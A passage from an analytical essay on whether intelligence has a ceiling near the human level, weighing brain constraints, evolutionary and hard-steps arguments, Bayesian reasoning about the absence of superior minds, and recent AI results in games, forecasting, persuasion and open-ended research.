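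Brain measurements don't solve this. Elephants have heavier brains than people do. Dividing an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal of its size puts humans first at 7.5, with bottlenose dolphins at 5.3, according to *Scientific American*. But *The Cosmic Zoo* warns against using this ratio to compare unrelated animals, since about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are outside its brain. *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence* (Dicke and Roth, 2016) finds that brain size, with or without a correction for body size, matches intelligence poorly even among mammals. Combining the number of neurons in the cortex with other traits gives a better fit.

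The formula's answers depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose one researcher scores intelligence by some number and another uses the square of that number. A level twice the human score on the first scale is four times the human score on the second. With a single case, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the ceiling is above this level if values are uniform on the first scale, but a 25 per cent chance if they are uniform on the second.

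The most serious problem is that the formula assumes a maximum, so it cannot be evidence for one. Levels of intelligence might instead follow a bell curve, or an exponential distribution, in which each further step up is rarer by the same factor. Neither has an upper end, and four values are too few to tell reliably whether they came from one of these distributions or from one with a fixed maximum. But even if a distribution with no upper end fit the data, intelligence could still have a limit. A bell curve fits adult height fairly well, yet it gives a tiny probability to a person ten metres tall, even though no human could grow to that height.

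If cases are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of $k+1$ cases is equally likely to be the highest, so the next case after the first $k$ has a 1 in $k+1$ chance of setting a new record. After four cases that chance is 20 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the next hundred beats the record is 100 in 104, or about 96 per cent. The best of four is therefore unlikely to be the best possible, though the new record might be only slightly higher. These odds would not apply to a machine that engineers designed, because it would not be a draw from the same distribution.

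### What limits a brain

Researchers can also directly study what stops brains from improving, which gives better evidence about a limit than counting species does. A 2011 Scientific American article surveyed the physical constraints on brains, each of which applies differently to machines, if at all.

Energy is the most obvious constraint. An adult's brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories burned at rest, or roughly 20 watts. A newborn's brain uses 65 per cent. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million adult brains, and its owners can pay for more. Energy limits machines too, through its price and the thermodynamics of computing, but how much an animal can eat doesn't determine where that limit lies.

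Birth limits the size of a baby's head. A wider pelvis would make labour safer but walking upright less efficient, so the human pelvis is a compromise. Computers have no similar constraint, because engineers can assemble them in place from parts.

Wiring is a subtler problem. Species with bigger brains usually have bigger neurons. Each neuron can connect to more of the others, but they are also farther apart, so the axons, the long fibres that carry signals between them, must be longer and thicker. Axons take up a larger share of bigger brains, yet connections still don't keep pace with brain size. Large brains cope by dividing into specialised areas with few long-distance links between them.

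Primates have partly escaped this problem because most of the neurons in their cortex stay small. An owl monkey's brain weighs twice as much as a marmoset's and has roughly twice as many neurons. In rodents, a similar doubling of brain mass adds only about 60 per cent more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A scientist who had studied only rodents might have concluded from this that human-level intelligence was impossible, which is a good reason to be careful about generalising from the limits of one design.

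Wiring constrains large computers too, because moving data between chips takes time and energy, and extra chips help less when they have to wait for one another. But engineers can rearrange the connections with each new model, whereas evolution has to modify the animals it already has.

Signals in the brain are slow, and making them faster takes a lot of energy. Doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. In the time the fastest nerve fibres would take to carry a signal across a human brain, light in an optical fibre could cross a machine 300 kilometres wide. Signal speed still limits machines, but at a much larger size than it limits brains.

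Noise limits how small neurons can be. Neurons produce electrical pulses by opening protein valves called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that a few opening at random won't set off a pulse. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in our brains probably fire by mistake about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Laughlin concludes that neurons in the cortex work close to the physical limit.

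Transistors also get less reliable as they shrink. According to the article, serious problems would arise at about 10 nanometres, when a single misplaced atom could change how a transistor behaves, though engineers might avoid them by redesigning the transistor. Chipmakers have since kept improving chips partly by changing the transistor's shape. Computers can also store extra bits to detect and correct errors. Noise therefore constrains machines too, but the 150-nanometre limit applies only to axons.

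Intelligence is subject to trade-offs as well as physical constraints. More of a good trait isn't always better, even for a single task. Persistence helps people solve problems, but someone who never gives up on a bad approach will solve few. Abilities can also compete with each other. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with a seemingly limitless memory who found faces hard to recognise because he noticed every change of expression and could not ignore it.

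A machine also has to decide when to abandon an approach, so the first kind of trade-off applies fully to it. But this trade-off only means that there is a best level of persistence, and a more capable machine could still do better by judging more accurately which approaches are worth pursuing. A machine can more easily avoid competition between abilities. It could run one copy with settings suited to detail and another with settings suited to general patterns, while a person has to do both with one brain.

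### The argument that evolution stopped for a reason

Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and thinks diminishing returns are more likely. This suggests a better argument for a ceiling near the human level. Humans dominate the planet largely because of their intelligence, so natural selection should have kept increasing it until further increases weren't worth having. If so, we are already near the point where returns diminish, and a machine would gain little from being more intelligent than us.

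Gerhard Roth, a Bremen neurobiologist who counts insects and fish among intelligent animals, told Scientific American that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals look very different at first glance, but that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory for sequences of events share the same basic arrangement. Unrelated lineages may arrive at the same design because there is little left to improve.

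This argument is flawed because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and greater intelligence requires more food and brings dangerous births and long childhoods. Brains stop evolving to be larger when a further increase would lose as many descendants as it gained. Better thinking might still be very useful at that point, but not enough to outweigh these disadvantages.

A simple model shows how the best amount of brainpower depends on the resources it uses. Suppose that $x$ units of brainpower bring a benefit of $a \ln x$ and use resources worth $p$ per unit. Returns diminish from the start, since each doubling of $x$ brings the same gain as the last. The net benefit, $a \ln x - px$, is highest at $x = a/p$. If a machine builder's $p$ is a hundredth of evolution's, the builder should therefore stop at a hundred times as much brainpower. But this hundredfold increase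 adds only about $4.6a$ to the benefit, the same as going from 1 unit to 100. Evolution's stopping point is thus no guide to where a machine builder should stop, though in this model going much further might bring only a moderate gain.

Evolution might also have stopped early for other reasons. A clever inventor bears all the disadvantages of a large brain but shares the invention with the rest of the group, so individuals may gain less from intelligence than the group does. Evolution also cannot start again with a better design. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at the University of Basel, compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

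Birds show that mammals have not found the best brain design in every respect. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Even if this overstates the bird's abilities, a fortyfold difference in weight makes it hard to believe that ape brains are as compact as brains can be. Engineers routinely borrow designs, but a species cannot borrow one from a distant relative, so apes never got the bird's version. The shared circuits that Roth points to may well be a good way to arrange neurons, but the bird example suggests that mammals' version of them could still be much improved.

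### Cooperation as a cap on intelligence

James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that evolution has reached its limit. One of the two ceilings he proposes on natural intelligence comes from living in groups. Cleverer primates are better at cheating, which undermines cooperation and keeps cooperative groups small. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Small groups cannot support the division of labour that writing and scholarship need, so intelligence stays low. Only one animal species out of more than a billion has got past this ceiling, so Miles puts the odds of the event that allowed humans to do it at about one in a billion.

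Miles attributes the second ceiling to culture. He says that once shared ideas replace family ties in holding groups together, natural selection can no longer act and intelligence stops rising. He expects any aliens to have stopped at the same point, with an average IQ of around 100. His position is close to the view that humans are about as stupid as a civilisation-building species can be, but he adds that evolution can go no further.

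The first ceiling is somewhat plausible for primates, but not every clever animal depends on a group. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* describes learning and memory in relatively unsocial cephalopods. This doesn't refute Miles, since no octopus has developed writing, but his account of primates isn't a general theory of intelligence. His odds are also doubtful, because if the first species to succeed kept others out, there would be only one success however easy the step was.

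Miles relies on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed human language as the last of eight major transitions in evolution, a list that also includes the origin of complex cells. Later theorists have narrowed the idea to cases where formerly independent organisms join into a new kind of individual, which excludes language. Language might still have been a rare achievement, but its place on the original list is not evidence of how improbable it was.

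The second ceiling is weaker. Natural selection continues as long as people have different numbers of surviving children for partly genetic reasons, and culture does not end this. Culture may stop selection from favouring intelligence, but Miles would need evidence for this, and the effect could vary between societies or planets. Even if he is right, he has shown only that evolution stops. He says that we are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally", and he treats human-level AI as something engineers may one day build. He fears they would use methods that resemble natural selection, and so produce a machine without compassion.

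### The hard-steps debate

Only one species on Earth has built a technological civilisation, which may still seem significant. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our evolution was extremely unlikely. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The Sun has a stable lifetime of about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through it. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match a star's lifetime even approximately. If intelligent life usually evolved in much less time than a star's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star's lifetime, the match would be a coincidence.

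Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than its star lasts. Most planets would then never produce intelligent life. On the few that did, it would tend to appear late, and only the inhabitants of those planets could observe when it appeared. He concluded that our evolution depended on one or more "hard" steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines these as steps "against the odds within the allowed time".

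The timing also gives an estimate of how many hard steps there were. Watson (2025) explains in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that on planets where all $n$ steps happen, the last one comes on average at a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the habitable period. A species that appears halfway through therefore suggests one hard step. Later research cut the Earth's habitable period to 5 or 6 billion years, so we arrived about 80 per cent of the way through, which suggests four. Watson then allows about 1.5 billion years for earlier steps to slowly change the atmosphere and climate, which lowers his estimate to two or three. He counts the origin of humans as one of them, because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

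Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth could not support us until recently. In the 2025 version of their paper, they estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 9 per cent or so of the planet's history. Fire needs more, about 88 per cent of today's level.

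They also question whether one-off events in evolution were improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have kept out later ones, or others may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists widely believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out. Our own ancestors may similarly have driven other human species, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction, though researchers still debate this.

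Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Their point about oxygen explains the early steps better than the last one. It explains why no technological species appeared during the Earth's first four billion years, but there has been enough oxygen for about 400 million years, and humans appeared only at the end of that period. Watson proposes a test using other planets. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should almost never find a planet with an atmosphere like ours. If there are no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets where life has had enough time, although astronomers would have to rule out oxygen from sources other than life.

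This debate is about how often minds like ours appear, not how intelligent a mind can be. But it helps us assess the suggestion in *Limits to Learning* that the other clever animals all ran into a barrier. If Watson is right, the barrier is an improbable step that our ancestors happened to take. If Mills and colleagues are right, other species may have lacked the right conditions or enough time, or we may have got in their way. On both accounts, the level where those animals stopped was not a ceiling on intelligence, because humans got past it. There could be another hard step above us, but we can't tell from either model whether there is, or whether it would be as hard for engineers as for evolution.

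## Whether the absence of minds above the best humans is evidence of a ceiling

Humans surpassed the other clever animals, but nobody has met a mind that surpasses ours, and this gives Kelly's question about why we can't be at the maximum much of its appeal. How much this absence tells us depends on how likely we would be to see a cleverer mind if such minds were possible. If you search a small flat and find no elephant, there is almost certainly none there, because an elephant is hard to miss, but a glance into the kitchen could easily miss ants.

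### How far the odds move

Take two hypotheses. Under $N$, the ceiling is near, and no mind of any kind can be much more capable than the best humans. Under $F$, the ceiling is far above us. The observation, $A$, is that the first technological species on a planet sees nothing smarter than itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(N \mid A)}{P(F \mid A)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(A \mid N)}{P(A \mid F)}$$

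The left side is the odds of a near ceiling after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours one hypothesis over the other. If the ceiling is near, the absence is certain, so $P(A \mid N) = 1$. If the absence would still be 90 per cent likely with a distant ceiling, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and someone who started at even odds should raise the probability of a near ceiling from 50 to 52.6 per cent.

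| Probability of the absence if the ceiling is far above us | Likelihood ratio | Near ceiling, starting from 50% | Near ceiling, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 50.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 52.6% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90.9% | 52.6% |

A ceiling near the level of the best humans would guarantee that we see no minds above it, so the absence of such minds can't count against a near ceiling. Kelly's side is therefore right about which way the evidence points, and the dispute is about how strong it is. If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.11, it would take 21 independent observations to raise the probability of a near ceiling from 50 to 90 per cent. Another 21 species on Earth wouldn't count as independent observations, because a single cause, such as our having got here first, could explain why none of them is cleverer than us.

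The absence of minds above the best humans is also partly a matter of definition. If someone twice as capable as anyone alive were born tomorrow, that person would become the best human, and we would still know of no mind above the best humans. Only other species, aliens and machines can provide evidence about a ceiling.

### Why the first technological species would see nothing smarter

For other species on Earth, 0.9 is probably too low. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main reason in his book *Superintelligence* (quoted on organism.earth). He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are well adapted to it.

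The first species intelligent enough for civilisation goes from farming to laboratories, and to wondering about the limits of intelligence, in about ten thousand years. Evolution hardly changes its brain in that time, so the species is still close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, wherever the ceiling is.

For that species to see a cleverer technological rival, a second lineage would have to overtake it within those ten thousand years. Suppose lineages reached our level once every million years on average, which is very generous for a planet that took more than four billion years to produce the first. The chance of another lineage reaching our level in ten thousand years would still be about 1 per cent (the top row of the table).

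Bostrom's claim is stronger than this argument requires. Fierce competition among our ancestors may have made them more intelligent than they needed to be to start a civilisation, and a somewhat less intelligent species might also have done so. The argument requires only that a species can start a civilisation while far below the upper limit of intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a closely related selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can make an observation only under certain conditions. They examine an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that engineers can probably produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. They imagine two extremes. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it develops on only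 one in $10^{1000}$ of them. Every civilisation in either scenario will find that evolution produced such intelligence on its own planet, so we can't infer which scenario is true from evolution's success on ours alone.

Shulman and Bostrom add that the first civilisation may keep later ones from evolving, much as Mills and colleagues suggest. If this is typical, civilisations will "mostly find themselves without comparably intelligent neighbours" even where such neighbours evolve easily. They are writing about neighbours as clever as us, but their point applies even more strongly to cleverer ones. A lineage would have to pass through levels of intelligence below ours before surpassing us, and we would already be hunting it or clearing its forest.

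Both arguments have a gap. As Shulman and Bostrom note, a first civilisation might not shut out its rivals if most intelligent animals couldn't manipulate the world well enough to make technology. Whales and dolphins, which they discuss, may be an example. A sea animal without hands could in principle be far more intelligent than any human, never build anything, and still be around for us to study, but nobody has found one. That is some evidence for a ceiling close to human level, although it may equally mean that a very large intellect doesn't help an animal that cannot make tools enough to justify the extra food it needs. The lack of such an animal is a fair reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.99.

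### The silent sky

The fact that humans were the first species on Earth to reach our level of intelligence doesn't explain why astronomers have found no trace of superintelligence elsewhere. Many stars are older than the Sun, and a civilisation that started a few million years before ours would have had plenty of time to build machines far beyond human ability, if such machines are possible.

The Great Filter is whatever keeps the universe looking empty. The forum post *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* distinguishes an early filter, which our ancestors got through, from a late one that stops technological civilisations from spreading between the stars. It adds that AI can't be the filter, because an AI that destroyed its makers would probably expand through the universe itself. This seems to make the apparent emptiness more informative, because if civilisations were common and superintelligence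 were possible, we should expect to see their machines even where the builders had died out.

But we would also see no sign of other civilisations if technological life were rare. Suppose the ceiling on intelligence is equally likely to be near the human level or far above it and, independently, civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare. If they are rare, we will see nothing wherever the ceiling is. If they are common, suppose the chance of seeing nothing is 10 per cent with a far ceiling and 50 per cent with a near one. The second figure is no higher because even people no cleverer than us might leave visible traces after a few million years.

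| Civilisations | Ceiling | Chance of a silent sky | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Far | 10% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Common | Near | 50% | 25% | 19.2% |
| Rare | Far | 100% | 25% | 38.5% |
| Rare | Near | 100% | 25% | 38.5% |

The silence raises the probability of a near ceiling from 50 to about 58 per cent, but it cuts the probability that civilisations are common from 50 to 23 per cent, so it is mostly evidence about how common civilisations are. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that civilisations are rare would raise their probability of a near ceiling to only 51 per cent.

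One way of reasoning about selection effects makes the silence much stronger evidence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of your kind. On tails only one person in a hundred would be in such a room, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. You would have favoured tails by 100 to 1 before seeing your room number, and seeing it brings you back to even odds.

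Now suppose that if the ceiling is far above us, the first civilisation in each region of space builds a superintelligence that settles the region before any other can evolve, so only one civilisation per region sees an empty sky. If the ceiling is near, a hundred do. Under self-sampling, the empty sky favours neither case, because every civilisation sees one in both. Under self-indication, it favours the near ceiling by 100 to 1, because a hundred times as many civilisations see one. Shulman and Bostrom credit Katja Grace with an argument of this kind, which concludes that we should lower our credence in AI capable of interstellar travel.

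They don't think the silence settles much. The strength of the argument depends on what else could explain the silence, for instance that interstellar travel is impractical for everyone, or that advanced civilisations hide from newcomers. The argument also relies on the self-indication assumption, which greatly favours the idea that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could vastly outnumber the others. In that case the empty galaxy may not be real, and whoever runs the simulation presumably has very advanced computers, so the silence would be much weaker evidence of a ceiling. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be completely certain of it, which many people will count against the assumption. Grace's argument also concerns travel more than thought, because a mind far above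 ours might still be unable to leave its own star.

### Games that machines have won

The premise that nobody knows of a mind above the best humans has long been false for single skills. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. The highest chess rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014, is more than 600 points below Howey's figure for the best programs. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

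In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. The next year DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, had beaten the version that defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. Professionals had studied Go for centuries, and in 2015 one of them could truthfully have said that nobody had ever seen play far above the best humans. That observation would have been a very poor guide to how well anyone could play.

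Howey says that the gains in chess have slowed, as one would expect in a game with a perfect strategy. But a flat rating is hard to interpret, because two very strong programs draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so a real improvement may hardly show. Organisers of computer tournaments get round this by starting games from lopsided openings, which give the better program more chance to win. The problem is smaller in Go, where White usually gets 6.5 or 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, and the half point rules out draws.

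Any test can run out of hard enough questions in this way, as METR's time-horizon tasks do at 16 hours. If a system answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, its successor can gain at most one question, even if it could also solve problems a hundred times harder. Finding out whether the ability itself has stopped growing requires harder questions or another measure, such as the time or money each system needs to get the same answers. If new systems gain little on the harder questions too, the ability has levelled off.

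### Two predictions about people holding their own

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is better understood as a technology like electricity or the internet than as a potential superintelligence. In a passage quoted by a reader of their site AI Snake Oil, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated ...", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

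AI has quickly caught up with humans at forecasting. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that humans still led, and projected that AI would overtake its selected Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

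The win is less decisive than it sounds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournament results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Luck matters too. If bots made up half of the strong entrants and were no better than the people, they would take at least three of the top five places half the time. The July result doesn't depend on a single tournament, but the same post explains that "parity" there means the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not be meaningfully better.

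These results also don't test exactly what they predicted. The Cup covers many kinds of events, from limits on data centres to the Pope's travels, and it doesn't pit an AI against a trained team with simple tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but it points to a weakness on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these. Experts there thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

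So the forecasting prediction still holds as worded, but I would not bet on it lasting. The writer at Telling the Future had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks their great advantage is capacity. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and it can read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He also lists flaws that look fixable, including trouble reading some web pages, and takes them as a sign that the systems are not close to their ceiling.

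### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured the change in agreement against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

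| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers, picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their shift rose to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Across the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

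The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had replied with 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the shift, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

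Word for word, the AI argued no better than a well-coached debater. This may give some support to the idea of a near ceiling, since there may be little room for anyone to argue better in fifty words. But outside the laboratory, the AI is not limited to fifty words. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a persuader who can marshal three times as many claims has more of the relevant ability, even if each claim is ordinary.

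The measure also has a maximum score, which can hide part of a persuader's advantage. The AI's advantage was 3.7 points among people at the 75th percentile of initial agreement with the proposal and 8.7 points among those at the 25th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. A better persuader might therefore show no larger advantage with such an audience.

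Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and changing someone's opinion of a policy doesn't test that. The fourth experiment comes closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Giving money away is against a person's narrow financial interest, but donors may be glad they gave to a children's charity, and the most anyone could lose was a pound. Nobody in the study tried to persuade people to hand over their savings or sign a bad contract.

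Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The study involved only text conversations between strangers, so a trusted doctor or an old friend might do much better than a debater. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their forecasting and persuasion predictions falsified or soon to be. Hackenburg and colleagues provide strong evidence that AI can beat trained people at persuasion in general, but the prediction is about persuading people to harm themselves, and that question is still almost entirely open.

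### Research questions without an answer key

AI systems are weaker where nobody can quickly score the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each question went to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. Members of the original research teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

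One agent's paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers'. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on its method after five. After a few unsuccessful tests, the other concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer compared to proof by example. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

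The sample is tiny, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both co-wrote the study, had a public position on how capable AI is. But the team released the reviews for others to check, and a run on one of the questions with a different model and different software (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex) produced much the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. Forecasting systems went from clearly behind to roughly level in about a year, so a failure in mid-2026 is weak evidence of where research ability will stop.

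Machines do far better in parts of research where a computer can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues list evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also cite a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, which, if it holds up, solves a problem that mathematicians had left open. But proving a given statement is a different skill from the ones the agents lacked, which were deciding which question is worth asking and when the evidence is good enough.

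### From single skills to general ability

We can't assume that a machine that is brilliant at chess is clever in other ways, as we usually do with people, whose abilities tend to go together. Shulman and Bostrom use chess programs as their example of an ability that doesn't carry over, because the underlying methods are hard to adapt to other tasks. A thousand separate programs, each superhuman at one game, would show that human performance is not the ceiling in those games, but they would not amount to a mind above ours.

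The recent results are harder to dismiss because they come from general-purpose models. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary commercial language models with written instructions, and the forecasting bots run on models of the same type. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 beat the professional fundraisers, while Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, failed at the research questions. The wins in forecasting and persuasion also seem to depend on the same few strengths, mainly speed and the capacity to handle a lot of information. Winning at both is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than winning at two unrelated tasks would be.

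No system has been shown to beat the best people across the board, so it is still true that nobody knows of a mind that is above the best humans in general. But chess and Go have shown that the best humans are not close to the limit of every skill. The near-ceiling hypothesis now requires that machines can pass us in one skill after another but never in the combination. That could be true if judgement about open questions has its own ceiling near the human level, but the machines' record is somewhat more surprising under a near ceiling than under a far one. If the record is only 90 per cent as likely under a near ceiling, it cancels the likelihood ratio of 1.11 from the absence of cleverer animals and returns the odds to where they started.

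## The charge that intelligence is romanticised, and what more of it buys

A high ceiling on intelligence would matter less if minds far above ours could achieve only slightly more than we can. Some critics think this is likely, and that forecasters miss it because they romanticise intelligence, crediting it with more power or worth than the evidence supports.

Kelly makes the best-known case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He lists five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman takeover: AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, engineers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like our own, they can make human intelligence in silicon, intelligence can expand without limit, and an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He finds no evidence for any of them and compares the belief built on them to a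 religion.

The charge of romanticism mostly concerns the belief that superintelligence would solve our problems. Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can help them choose experiments, but a model runs faster than the thing it models only by leaving something out, so someone still has to check it against reality. He accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and says he could be wrong about the rest.

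*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, complains that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would deliver the promised benefits. Poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests, and a brilliant plan achieves nothing if they refuse to follow it. It adds that a system with every cognitive ability at its maximum might take too long to build and run to help with the climate, while a more limited system might lack the one ability the problem requires.

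This is a strong objection to the proposal the chapter attacks, that we should use more energy on AI now in the hope that AI will later repair the climate. Nobody should risk that much for a benefit without some idea of how it would come about. The objection is weaker against people who fear superintelligence, since a machine could do harm in ways nobody had described beforehand.

Another version of the charge is that the "super" in superintelligence refers only to more speed, memory and copies, and that the machines would otherwise reason much as we do. A forecaster can accept this without changing the forecast, for the same reason that Chollet's definition of intelligence does little to limit what machines achieve.

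The economist Noah Smith suggests in a 2026 post on his newsletter, Noahpinion, that many intelligent people tacitly assume the quality that made them stand out is "the fundamental stuff of the Universe". He thinks this helps explain why so many people in the tech industry find it heretical to call intelligence one factor of production among many.

### Three claims in one

The charge combines three claims: that people who prize intelligence overrate it, that intelligence has a ceiling, and that each further gain in intelligence achieves less in the world than the last. All three could be true, but none implies either of the others.

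To see why, suppose that numbers could measure both intelligence and achievement, and that the best human scores 1 on each. If achievement rises by one point every time intelligence doubles, returns diminish from the start, as in the earlier model of brainpower. Yet neither quantity has a ceiling, and a mind with an intelligence of 1,024 achieves 11 times as much as the best human. Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence* similarly holds that infinite intelligences would be much more useful than the smartest people alive, but still fall far short of near-magical powers.

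Suppose instead that intelligence cannot rise above 3, and that achievement is the square of intelligence. Going from 1 to 2 adds three points of achievement and going from 2 to 3 adds five, so returns increase all the way up to the ceiling on intelligence.

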